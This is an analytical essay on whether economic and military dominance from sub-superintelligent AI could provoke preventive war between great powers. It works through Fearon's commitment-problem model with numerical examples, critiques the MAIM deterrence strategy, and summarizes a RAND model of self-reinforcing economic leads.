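# Whether Economic and Military Dominance from AI Short of Superintelligence Is Itself Destabilizing

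## The question, and why a change in relative power can cause war

Artificial intelligence (AI) changes the relative power of states when it makes some richer or better armed faster than others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that scholars of international relations have so far written mostly about narrow AI, which works only within particular domains. Writers who expect far more capable systems tend to worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI between these two levels can do much or all of the work people do without being vastly better than them at nearly everything. If one great power had plenty of it and another had little, they could end up far apart in wealth and military strength even without superintelligence.

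This middle ground matters because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival powers deter any bid for sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As long as none of them made such a bid, great powers would go on competing through AI in their economies and armed forces. The question is whether that competition could upset the balance between them as badly as a bid for superintelligence would.

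A development is destabilizing if it raises the chance of war between great powers, either by giving one of them a reason to attack early or by making crises harder to contain. The RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses "instability" similarly, to mean conflict between states. Its editors allow that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might also disrupt economies and institutions without leading to war. Most of the contributors take AGI to be a fairly autonomous system that can do a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person.

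### Three routes to war

A declining state may start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

A crisis can also escalate when both sides believe that whoever strikes first is more likely to win, because each then sees every extra day of talks as helping the other. This can happen even if neither side is in long-term decline.

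Coercion can also lead to war. A state with a big enough lead may be able to demand territory or political submission and get it without fighting. War comes when the weaker side refuses, and a state that expects to be coerced later may refuse early. In 1939 Finland declined to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop at the islands.

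Three ideas from the study of international relations help in judging how likely any of this is.

The balance of power is the distribution of strength among states, and in a narrower sense a distribution that leaves no state able to dominate the rest. States maintain it by arming and by forming alliances. In classical European diplomacy they also practiced "compensation", in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, giving them less reason to attack it. AI makes the balance harder to judge because governments cannot count it as easily as planes and missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe the available measurements of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems, reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and go to war, each thinking it had a good chance of winning.

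The security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, even though neither wants this. AI is unusually likely to create this problem. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical. A country that builds data centers purely to get richer therefore has trouble proving it, and a cautious rival will plan for the possibility that they have a military purpose. The dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. Fearon objects that two frightened states would still do better to strike a bargain than to fight, so something else must keep them from reaching one.

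A secure second strike is a nuclear force that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. When both sides have one, neither can disarm the other by striking first, however large its economy or conventional army. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile. Fearon argues, in a 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that AI will not end mutual vulnerability. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis even if the fear were groundless.

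### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so there is nearly always a deal that both sides should prefer to fighting. Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Either can reject a split and fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The puzzle is why states ever fail to reach such a deal.

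One explanation is that each state has poor information about the other's strength. If both are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Talking does not reliably solve this problem, because states have reasons to bluff about their strength. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the main danger from AGI lies in a long period before it arrives when nobody knows what rivals have.

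Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, can lead to war even when both states are fully informed. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining one may prefer to fight now. His model has two states, A rising and B declining, which divide a prize, such as territory, every year forever. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize forever. A wins a war in the first year with probability p₁, and a war in any later year with a higher probability p₂. Both states value next year's prize at δ times this year's, where 0 < δ < 1. War reduces B's payoff by c, in units where holding the whole prize for one year is worth 1. Holding it forever is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ).

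The solution runs backwards from the later years. By then A is strong and asks for as much as B will bear. B's alternative is a war that it would win with probability 1 − p₂, so A can take a yearly share of

x₂ = p₂ + (1 − δ)c

and leave B exactly as well off as if it had fought. B foresees this in the first year. The most A can do to buy B off is to hand over the entire prize for that one year. Promises about later years add nothing, because A will by then have both the means and the motive to break them. B therefore compares these two amounts:

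War now: (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

Peace: 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ)

It attacks if war is worth more. Putting in the value of x₂ and multiplying everything by (1 − δ) leaves

δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)²c.

The left side grows with the shift in power, and the right side is the threshold the shift has to pass. B fears "the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's phrase, and does not expect A to attack it later. Nobody in the model is greedy, confused or misinformed.

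### What the numbers give

Suppose δ = 0.9, so that holding the prize forever is worth ten times as much as holding it for one year. Suppose also that the two sides are evenly matched today (p₁ = 0.5) and that B's losses from war equal the value of one year of the prize (c = 1). Fighting now is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B.

Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.6. A will then take 0.7 of the prize every year and leave B with 0.3. Peace is worth 3.7 to B, 1 for the full prize this year plus 2.7 for all later years, so B attacks. The left side of the formula is 0.04, above the threshold of 0.01. If A's chance will rise only to 0.55, peace is worth 4.15 to B, the left side falls to −0.005, and B stays at peace. The tipping point is a little under 0.57.

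So a gain of ten percentage points in A's chance of victory is enough for war, but a gain of five is not. The speed of the gain matters as much as its size. If A's chance of victory rises from 0.5 to 0.6 by one percentage point a year, the condition for war is never met, because B never loses enough in one year to make fighting worthwhile. However, Krainin (2015) derives a condition under which relatively slow but persistent shifts also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

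A high enough cost of war can outweigh any shift in power. With c = 100, as a stand-in for nuclear war, the threshold becomes 1, which the left side cannot reach because p₂ cannot exceed 1 and δ is 0.9. (Strictly, the formula holds only while A's later demand x₂ is no more than the whole prize, and at c = 100 that fails. But holding the prize for ever is worth only ten years of it, so a war that costs a hundred would leave even a certain winner far worse off.) Much lower costs are also enough. With even odds, fighting is worth 5 − c to B, while A can always offer a full year of the prize, worth 1. Once c reaches 4, no shift in power gives B a reason to attack.

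This is reassuring only if the attack B is considering would cost that much, and a limited one might not. A cyberattack on a rival's data centers, or quieter sabotage, might cost the attacker a tenth of a year's prize, which would lower the threshold to 0.001. The formula does not apply to sabotage unchanged, because the winner in Fearon's model keeps the whole prize forever, whereas the victim of sabotage can rebuild. Still, B stayed at peace in the nuclear case only because an attack would have cost so much, and that reason does not apply to a cheap attack.

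A risk of nuclear war also deters much less than the certainty of one. The states in this model weigh gambles by their average result, so if an attack has a 1 percent chance of setting off a war with a loss of 100, that risk adds an expected loss of 1. This equals the c = 1 at which B attacked in the example. A 4 percent chance would be enough to deter B. Real leaders may not reason like this, and they would have little idea whether the true figure was 1 percent or 4. But governments sometimes accept such risks. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, and suggest that a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

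The exact thresholds are less reliable than the general pattern. More patient states are more warlike in the model. With δ = 0.99, B attacks over a rise from 0.5 to 0.51 even if war costs ten years of the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains this odd result while discussing a related model that Fearon published in 1996. When the cost of war is a fixed sum, it becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits as δ approaches 1. Powell prefers to assume that fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits. For very patient states, the condition for war then becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over eleven points causes war. If war destroys half or more, no shift can. All-out nuclear war is a bad response to decline in both versions, but they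 give quite different estimates of how large a shift is dangerous when the war would be smaller.

### When striking first pays

The escalating crisis is closely related to preventive war. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Both would benefit from a deal to leave each other alone, but with no sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on it. In his one-round version of the model, A wins with probability p_f if it attacks first and with a lower probability p_s if it has to defend. No peaceful division can hold once p_f − p_s exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, this time measured as shares of the whole prize. For instance, if striking first raises A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, peace breaks down when the combined costs are less than a fifth of the prize.

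Powell shows that an advantage to striking first creates the same commitment problem, but within a crisis instead of over years. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power in the rival's favor.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused a war by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would attack no matter how diplomats settled the dispute. Until then, they had been living in peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other problems worse, by shrinking the set of deals that both sides would honor. Military AI could do the same. Rendall and colleagues expect faster, more automated warfare to leave leaders less time to decide, and they describe a case specific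 to cyberattack in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems.

### Why the source of the shift does not matter

Fearon's condition applies whatever causes the difference between p₁ and p₂, whether a new weapon, a conquest or fast economic growth. Powell lists unequal growth rates among the ordinary causes of shifts in power. AI short of superintelligence can therefore meet the condition if it changes the odds of victory by enough and quickly enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half the experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Skeptics answer that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which would slow the economic effect.

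Past economic growth has usually been too slow to start a war in this way. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) gives the example of Japan and Germany, whose economies rose rapidly relative to the American one in the 1980s without the United States treating them as security threats. Both had decided not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons. On this view, dangerous shifts in power come from decisions, such as Iran's choice whether to build a bomb, rather than from growth rates. The objection has force, but Japan and West Germany were also American allies, so they are weak evidence for it. A government would likewise have to decide to turn an AI-driven economy into military power. The risk of war would depend heavily on how fast it could do so and whether rivals would see it happening.

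If a rising state knows that its rise invites attack, it might limit its own power. States have created demilitarized zones and abandoned armament programs for this reason, and Chadefaux (2011) asks in *Bargaining over power* why they do not always do so. Giving up power is much more effective than promising not to misuse it. Before 1914, Russian leaders might have wished to assure Austria-Hungary that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this deal was not worth proposing because it was plainly unenforceable. A stronger Russia would have pushed anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it. He argues that this problem made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War on its own.

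AI makes such promises harder still, according to Patell and Guest (2026) in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They consider a case in which the United States gains overwhelming power from AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and rivals fear that it will "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, so agreeing to it proves little. Intentions can also change, because governments change and people may want more once they can get it. Patell and Guest still see some hope, because rivals will be unsure whether such dominance is possible, whether the United States will reach it and whether it would last. Given that uncertainty, partial reassurance may be enough to keep a rival from attacking.

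That uncertainty can also make war less likely. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the technology can really do. Many leaders may not yet believe AI is powerful enough to start a war over. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. This reason for calm would be weaker if AI were already visibly affecting factories and armies. The newsletter Import AI (2025) concluded from RAND's research on the subject that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI could become may itself make war more likely.

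Burdette and Demelash's working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that push states toward preventive attack and applies them to AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that an attack is relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. Fearon's model suggests a reason. The state with the monopoly would lose relative power once a follower caught up, and it would be deciding whether to fight when its chances of winning were best.

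## The 2025 Superintelligence Strategy and the competition it treats as safe

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks has compared the strategy's three parts with American policy in the Cold War, which he said relied on nuclear deterrence, keeping fissile material away from rogue actors and containing the Soviet Union (The Washington Times, 2025). The first two carry over to AI fairly directly, but he replaced containment with "strategic competition" with China. Containment tried to stop a rival's power from spreading, whereas competition lets both sides grow as strong as they can, so safety depends heavily on whether the other two parts catch everything dangerous.

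The deterrent is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which sabotage might start with covert operations that spoil training runs and end with physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already drifting into this kind of standoff, whether or not anyone plans it. They recommend making it safer by spelling out the steps of escalation in advance, putting AI data centers far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

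Nonproliferation deals with terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and companies would guard their model weights, the files that make up a trained AI system. Competitiveness covers most of the rest, including AI weapons, domestic chip factories, laws for AI agents and ways to keep politics stable while machines take over jobs.

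A table in the paper lists "destabilizing superweapons" under deterrence and a "shifting basis of power" under competitiveness. The second phrase refers to the prospect that AI will do work that people do now, so that a country's strength depends less on its population and more on its chips. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that if AI can do most or all labor, the amount of AI a country can run becomes a main source of its economic power, as labor is today, even if nobody gains full strategic dominance. The table therefore implies that a state should threaten sabotage if it fears a rival's superweapon, but strengthen its own economy if it fears a rival's economic power.

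Hendrycks and colleagues make the same division when they discuss information security. They want AI companies to keep terrorists out, but they think shutting out a superpower's spies would be too burdensome. They would instead channel the rivalry between superpowers into chips and drones, and they return to the idea of channeling rivalry in their conclusion. This makes some sense, because if each superpower can steal the other's models, neither can keep a long lead in software, and they must compete over hardware, which nobody can copy over a network. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also expects theft to narrow the gap, since it could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

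A stolen model still needs chips to run on, though. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with the same models. Theft would make the two sides' AI equally good, but a country with ten times as many chips could still run roughly ten times as many copies of the same AI engineer.

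### Two kinds of dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues do not regard all economic and military competition as harmless. In one figure, they warn of "destabilizing bids for economic and military dominance". They also distinguish two levels of advantage that a new weapon might bring. Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A strategic monopoly would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy.

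*Superintelligence Strategy* lists next-generation drones as a superweapon, but drones are also one of the two things it proposes superpowers compete over. Hendrycks and colleagues might accept ordinary drones and object only to revolutionary ones, but a state that had automated the production of ordinary drones would already own many of the factories it needed to build revolutionary ones. Missile defense raises a similar problem. A shield that could stop nearly every incoming warhead would go a long way toward a strategic monopoly, and Hendrycks and colleagues observe that industrial capacity determines how fast a state could build such a shield. Economic growth would therefore make the shield easier to build, even if that growth came only from permitted competition.

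*Superintelligence Strategy* defines competitiveness, in an appendix, as "relative power over other states", which one state can gain only if another loses it. If the American and Chinese economies both tripled in size, both populations would be much richer, but neither country would be more competitive in this sense. The paper's warning that the loss of Taiwan's chips could make China a "unipolar force" reflects the same outlook.

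*Superintelligence Strategy* also cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, who called for preventive war against the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age. The example supports the paper's claim that states may attack rather than let a rival acquire a terrible weapon. It also supports a broader claim, which the paper does not draw from it, that states may consider war even over a shift to rough parity. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb at the time, and Russell was willing to contemplate war even though a Soviet bomb would have ended that monopoly without putting the Soviet Union ahead. But no such war took place, and that counts for at least as much as Russell's proposal.

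### What would trigger sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Read literally, this includes a disadvantage against a rival that has no superintelligence project but uses far more AI in its factories, laboratories and armed forces.

Elsewhere they describe a narrower trigger for sabotage. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expect China or Russia to threaten sabotage if the United States approaches "recursively-improving superintelligence" or is about to gain a monopoly on power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, single out one activity, the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without the human researchers who now work alongside them. Their example is a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state designing the next generation of AI.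 They reject "AGI" as a trigger because the term means too little to shape anyone's expectations.

In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja write that many traditional differences in military strength are "costly but bearable", whereas a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. Many past differences were surely bearable. China, for example, lived for decades with an American navy much stronger than its own. But it is less clear that subnuclear dominance would be bearable, since by definition it lets one state subdue others. Hendrycks and Khoja do not argue the point, because their subject is superintelligence.

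Each reading of the trigger has a problem. If only a recursion or an imminent monopoly counts, a state could automate its industry and build overwhelming conventional forces without setting off the deterrent. If any large disadvantage counts, the deterrent covers this case too, but a country's economic growth then becomes a reason to attack it, so the competition that was meant to be safe is no longer safe.

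Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness in reply to a related complaint, that MAIM lacks clear red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be. Still, no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example works because a government can easily refrain from attacking power grids. Giving up economic growth is much harder. Under a vague threat against growth, each government would have to guess how much growth was safe, and one that expected to be attacked anyway would have little reason to hold back.

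States would also have to tell a "destabilizing AI project" from acceptable use. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, so that states need not rely only on spies. AI systems could do some of the inspecting by examining a rival's code and reporting only whether it complied with the rules. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

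Even if the inspections worked perfectly, inspectors might certify that a million AI engineers in a rival's data centers were designing ships, turbines and machine tools, and that none were designing new AI. All of this would be acceptable use, yet it might still change the balance of power. A declining state would also want to know how strong its rival will be in five years, and inspections can only show what a data center is doing now.

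### The objection, premise by premise

The case against treating this competition as safe comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A great power will consider attacking a rival's AI if it expects the rival's lead to leave it defenseless or badly exposed to coercion.
2. Its reason for attacking comes from how much power it expects to lose and how soon. Whether a superintelligence project or ordinary growth causes the loss makes no difference.
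3. AI short of superintelligence could cause a large enough loss, quickly enough, through economic growth, automated arms production or conventional military superiority.
4. The strategy encourages states to compete in these ways, and its clearest trigger for sabotage, the intelligence recursion, does not cover them.
5. So the competition that the strategy treats as safe could give a great power the same reason to attack that a superintelligence project would.

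Hendrycks and colleagues more or less supply the first premise, although they apply it to superintelligence. The second follows from Fearon's model of the commitment problem, with one qualification. A rival has an extra reason to stop a superintelligence project, because its makers could lose control of the superintelligence, which would threaten everybody. Ordinary growth does not obviously bring that danger to the same degree.

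The fourth premise describes the current text of Superintelligence Strategy, and would become false if a revision added a second trigger, such as a limit on the size of drone forces. Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, which combines a claim about how much AI can do with a claim about how much loss a nuclear-armed state will tolerate. Someone could accept the first claim and deny the second.

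### The case for leaving growth alone

The main argument for treating this competition as safe is that nuclear weapons would still deter attack. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence might struggle to disarm a nuclear power before that country noticed and reacted. If so, weaker AI should find it even harder. A government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Delaney expects that even if swarms of tiny drones jammed missile launchers with small explosions, perhaps dozens of warheads would remain ready for retaliation. Wildeford also expects that a country behind in AI could harden its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible second strike.

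A state facing subnuclear dominance would thus keep its ability to destroy the other side's cities. It might lose influence, markets and wars on its borders, but it could be fairly confident of surviving, so it would have much less reason to risk attacking. This seems to be the strongest argument for the strategy's division of threats. The argument is weaker for coercion over smaller stakes. A government may doubt that its nuclear weapons will stop a much stronger neighbor from taking a disputed island, because using them for that would be suicidal.

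Economic shifts also tend to be slower and easier to see than a laboratory breakthrough. The RAND analyst Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many of AI's advantages to take years to become tangible, since people must validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. Slower shifts are generally less dangerous in Fearon's model, and they give the weaker state time to copy the leader, find allies or bargain.

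People disagree about how quickly ordinary AI-driven growth would change the military balance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from the start of an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think gives rivals plenty of time to respond. If ordinary growth took two decades to change the balance, it would clearly be a different sort of problem, but if it took three years, speed would no longer distinguish the competition they permit from the project they would sabotage.

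When both governments can see each other's factories, they are less likely to start a war because they misjudged their relative strength. But seeing a rival's factories can also convince a government that it is falling behind, and a government must believe that before it starts a preventive war.

Growth could also support détente. Hendrycks and colleagues hold out the prospect of "unprecedented prosperity", and a country that is getting rich quickly has a lot to lose from war. Delaney's analysis helps explain why even a dominant state might leave its rivals alone. He distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which a state would almost certainly get its way, from an overwhelming one, with which it could do so with negligible losses. If a state with only a decisive advantage confronted a rival, it might still divert resources from its own explosive growth and lose the gains from trade.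 It might also put some of its cities at risk if the rival's nuclear forces were partly intact.

Subnuclear dominance would usually leave the leader in this position, able to win most contests but only with heavy losses. Its rivals would then have to bet that the prospect of such losses would keep deterring it from war as it grew stronger. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any advance promise that would bind the leader. He raises the possibility of writing into the official specification for American AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a replacement without this safeguard. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

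A final defense of the strategy is that the alternatives look worse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their "multipolar" strategy with leaving AI development alone, halting it everywhere, and seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. None of these three plainly deals better with unequal growth. Extending MAIM to cover economic growth could make matters worse. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intends. That risk would be greater if the sabotage were openly meant to slow the whole economy. A defender of the strategy could therefore grant that the permitted competition is dangerous but maintain that no rule against it would help, which is a more modest and believable claim than that the competition is safe.

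### What the debate over MAIM implies for slower forms of dominance

Critics of MAIM have mostly argued about superintelligence, but some of their points apply at least as well to a rival that outgrows everyone else without it.

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three steps, using China and the United States as his example. China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence (he gives this about 70 percent). China would respond by sabotaging American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent). The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the three gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence.

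Delaney does not state the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down, but the same numbers put it at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. Refusing need not lead to war, because the United States might carry on in hardened underground data centers or retaliate in a limited way. But a great-power war is most likely in this scenario, which is not much less likely than the one in which MAIM works.

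For AI short of superintelligence, the first figure ought to be lower, mainly because China could count on its nuclear deterrent, though it would not be zero. Delaney counts China as near-totally disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or if the country "is no longer a great power on the international stage". A country could meet the second condition by falling far enough behind economically, without conquest or superintelligence.

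The second figure should fall too. Delaney lists possible forms of sabotage in order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs, assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear detonations high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the continent. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before. The milder forms might set back a single project, but they would hardly slow an economy that ran AI in thousands of places. The third figure might fall furthest. The United States could abandon one frightening project and keep most of what it wants, but backing down over growth itself would mean agreeing to stay poorer and weaker than it could be, which no elected government would find easy. On these guesses, which are rougher than Delaney's own, sabotage over ordinary growth would be less likely to happen and less likely to end in a settlement if it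 did.

He also doubts that there is a threshold at which superintelligence confers supremacy. Supremacy depends on the gap between the two sides, which the leader could widen by "salami-slicing", adding a little computing power at a time so that no single step seems worth a war. Ordinary economic growth has the same effect without anyone intending it. Because a worried rival has no obvious moment to attack, war is somewhat less likely, but the two sides also lack a clear point at which to stop and negotiate.

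Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller criticized MAIM in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. In Mazarr's later summary, they argued that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war, and nobody could say when the critical moment had come. The result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed escalation steps and better inspection would reduce them. This is a reasonable reply about superintelligence. It does less to defend the competition over chips and drones that Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend,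 though states would no doubt compete over both anyway.

Mazarr has since argued that this picture is too binary. He objects that Hendrycks and colleagues never explain precisely how AI would upset the balance of power, except to claim that it tends to favor attackers. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive unevenly, far ahead in some fields and barely useful in others, so that no single moment would let one country impose its will. If he is right, a sudden panic is less likely. But a long relative decline does not require such a moment, and one country might outgrow another through the kind of gradual, cumulative progress he describes.

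According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts already see the contest as gradual, with the application and spread of AI mattering as much as the raw capability of the best models. They do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. That is reassuring for now, but it also means they think the competition that *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as safer will do much to decide who comes out ahead. Mazarr's alternative, built on restraint and resilience, includes enough American investment to avoid "falling decisively behind". China presumably wants to avoid that too, and both can do so only if they stay roughly level.

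Russia is in a worse position than either. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing about superintelligence, think that countries with weak AI programs, including Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. But even short of superintelligence, the chance to compete economically offers little to a country with few advanced chips, and stolen models would not make up for the shortage. If American and Chinese AI kept growing, Russia's standing as a great power would depend increasingly on its nuclear weapons, and it would have good reason to treat even a doubtful threat to them as existential.

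## RAND's model of lasting economic dominance

A lead in AI threatens the balance of power most if it keeps growing. Technological leads have usually shrunk, as Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors did once other countries learned to copy the technology. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how artificial general intelligence would have to differ from earlier technologies for a lead to last. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up in time, barring a large outside shock.

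The term covers only wealth. A country with such an advantage might be unable to win a war, or might not want one, and Sytsma takes no position on how its wealth would turn into military power. He assumes AGI in the strong sense of AI that can do every task a person can, but he doesn't assume that it is more productive than people.

### Three gaps and the loops between them

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks how far ahead the leader is in technology (how good its AI is), deployment (how much of that AI its economy uses) and hardware (the chips, data centers and energy that run it). Sytsma measures each gap as a difference in natural logarithms. A gap of zero means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 1.6 five times as much and 4.6 a hundred times as much.

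The gaps feed one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wide use produces data and experience that make the AI better. Both raise income, and the leader spends some of the extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI. Meanwhile the follower copies the technology, the leader's economy runs out of easy places to use AI, and rivals build data centers of their own. Six numbers set the strength of these forces:

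| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | yearly rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | the same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | the same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | how much a deployment gap adds to the technology gap each year, through learning | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | how much a technology gap adds to the deployment gap each year | 0 to 1 |
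| μ | how much an income gap adds to the hardware gap each year, through investment | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative λ means the gap closes if nothing else adds to it. When λ is −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means AI research is self-reinforcing, because better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, though in his model the term covers weak versions as well as runaway ones.

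The leader starts three months to two years ahead, and this lead then fades. The later outcome depends on the six numbers.

### When a lead widens

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the head start is over. Hold the deployment gap at some size D. Learning adds βD to the technology gap every year, while copying removes a fraction |λx| of it (the bars mean the size of a number, ignoring its sign). The technology gap therefore settles at βD/|λx|. A gap of that size adds ρβD/|λx| to the deployment gap each year, and |λz|D drains away. The lead widens if more flows in than drains out, which happens when

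βρ > λxλz.

The right side is positive because it multiplies two negative numbers. Even while the follower copies the leader's technology, the lead will still grow if learning and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough.

When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot run all the AI it would like to, so the hardware gap H takes the place of D. The technology gap settles at βH/|λx|. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is the sum of the technology and hardware gaps. Extra income then adds μ(βH/|λx| + H) to the hardware gap each year while |λh|H drains away, and the lead widens when

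βμ > λx(λh + μ).

ρ no longer appears because finding more uses for AI does not help a country that has no spare chips. The outcome now depends on how much of its extra income the leader spends on hardware.

If λx is positive, neither right-hand side can be positive anywhere in the ranges above, and the lead always widens. Slow investment gives the follower time by delaying the lead's full effect on income, but it does not change the forces that determine whether the lead grows. A lead of 1 in technology and deployment combined makes the leader about twice as rich at first, and 2.7 times as rich once factories and other ordinary capital have caught up.

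### Two leads that look alike at first

Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of numbers. In the "development flywheel", every gap shrinks quickly by itself (all three λs are −0.2), but learning and deployment reinforce each other very strongly (β and ρ are 0.9) and the leader reinvests heavily (μ is 0.1). In the "stable gap", the λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. A third scenario, the "scaling wall", has fast copying and weak feedback. Putting the numbers into the two conditions, and solving the equations for the long-run speed, gives:

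| Scenario | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04; gap doubles in about 1 year | 0.09 > 0.02; gap doubles in about 4.5 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225; gap doubles in about 5 years | 0.01 < 0.015; gap halves in about 32 years |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625; gap halves in about 4 years | 0.0005 < 0.06; gap halves in about 3 years |

These gaps are logarithmic, so each doubling of a gap squares the ratio between the two blocs. A ratio of 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256.

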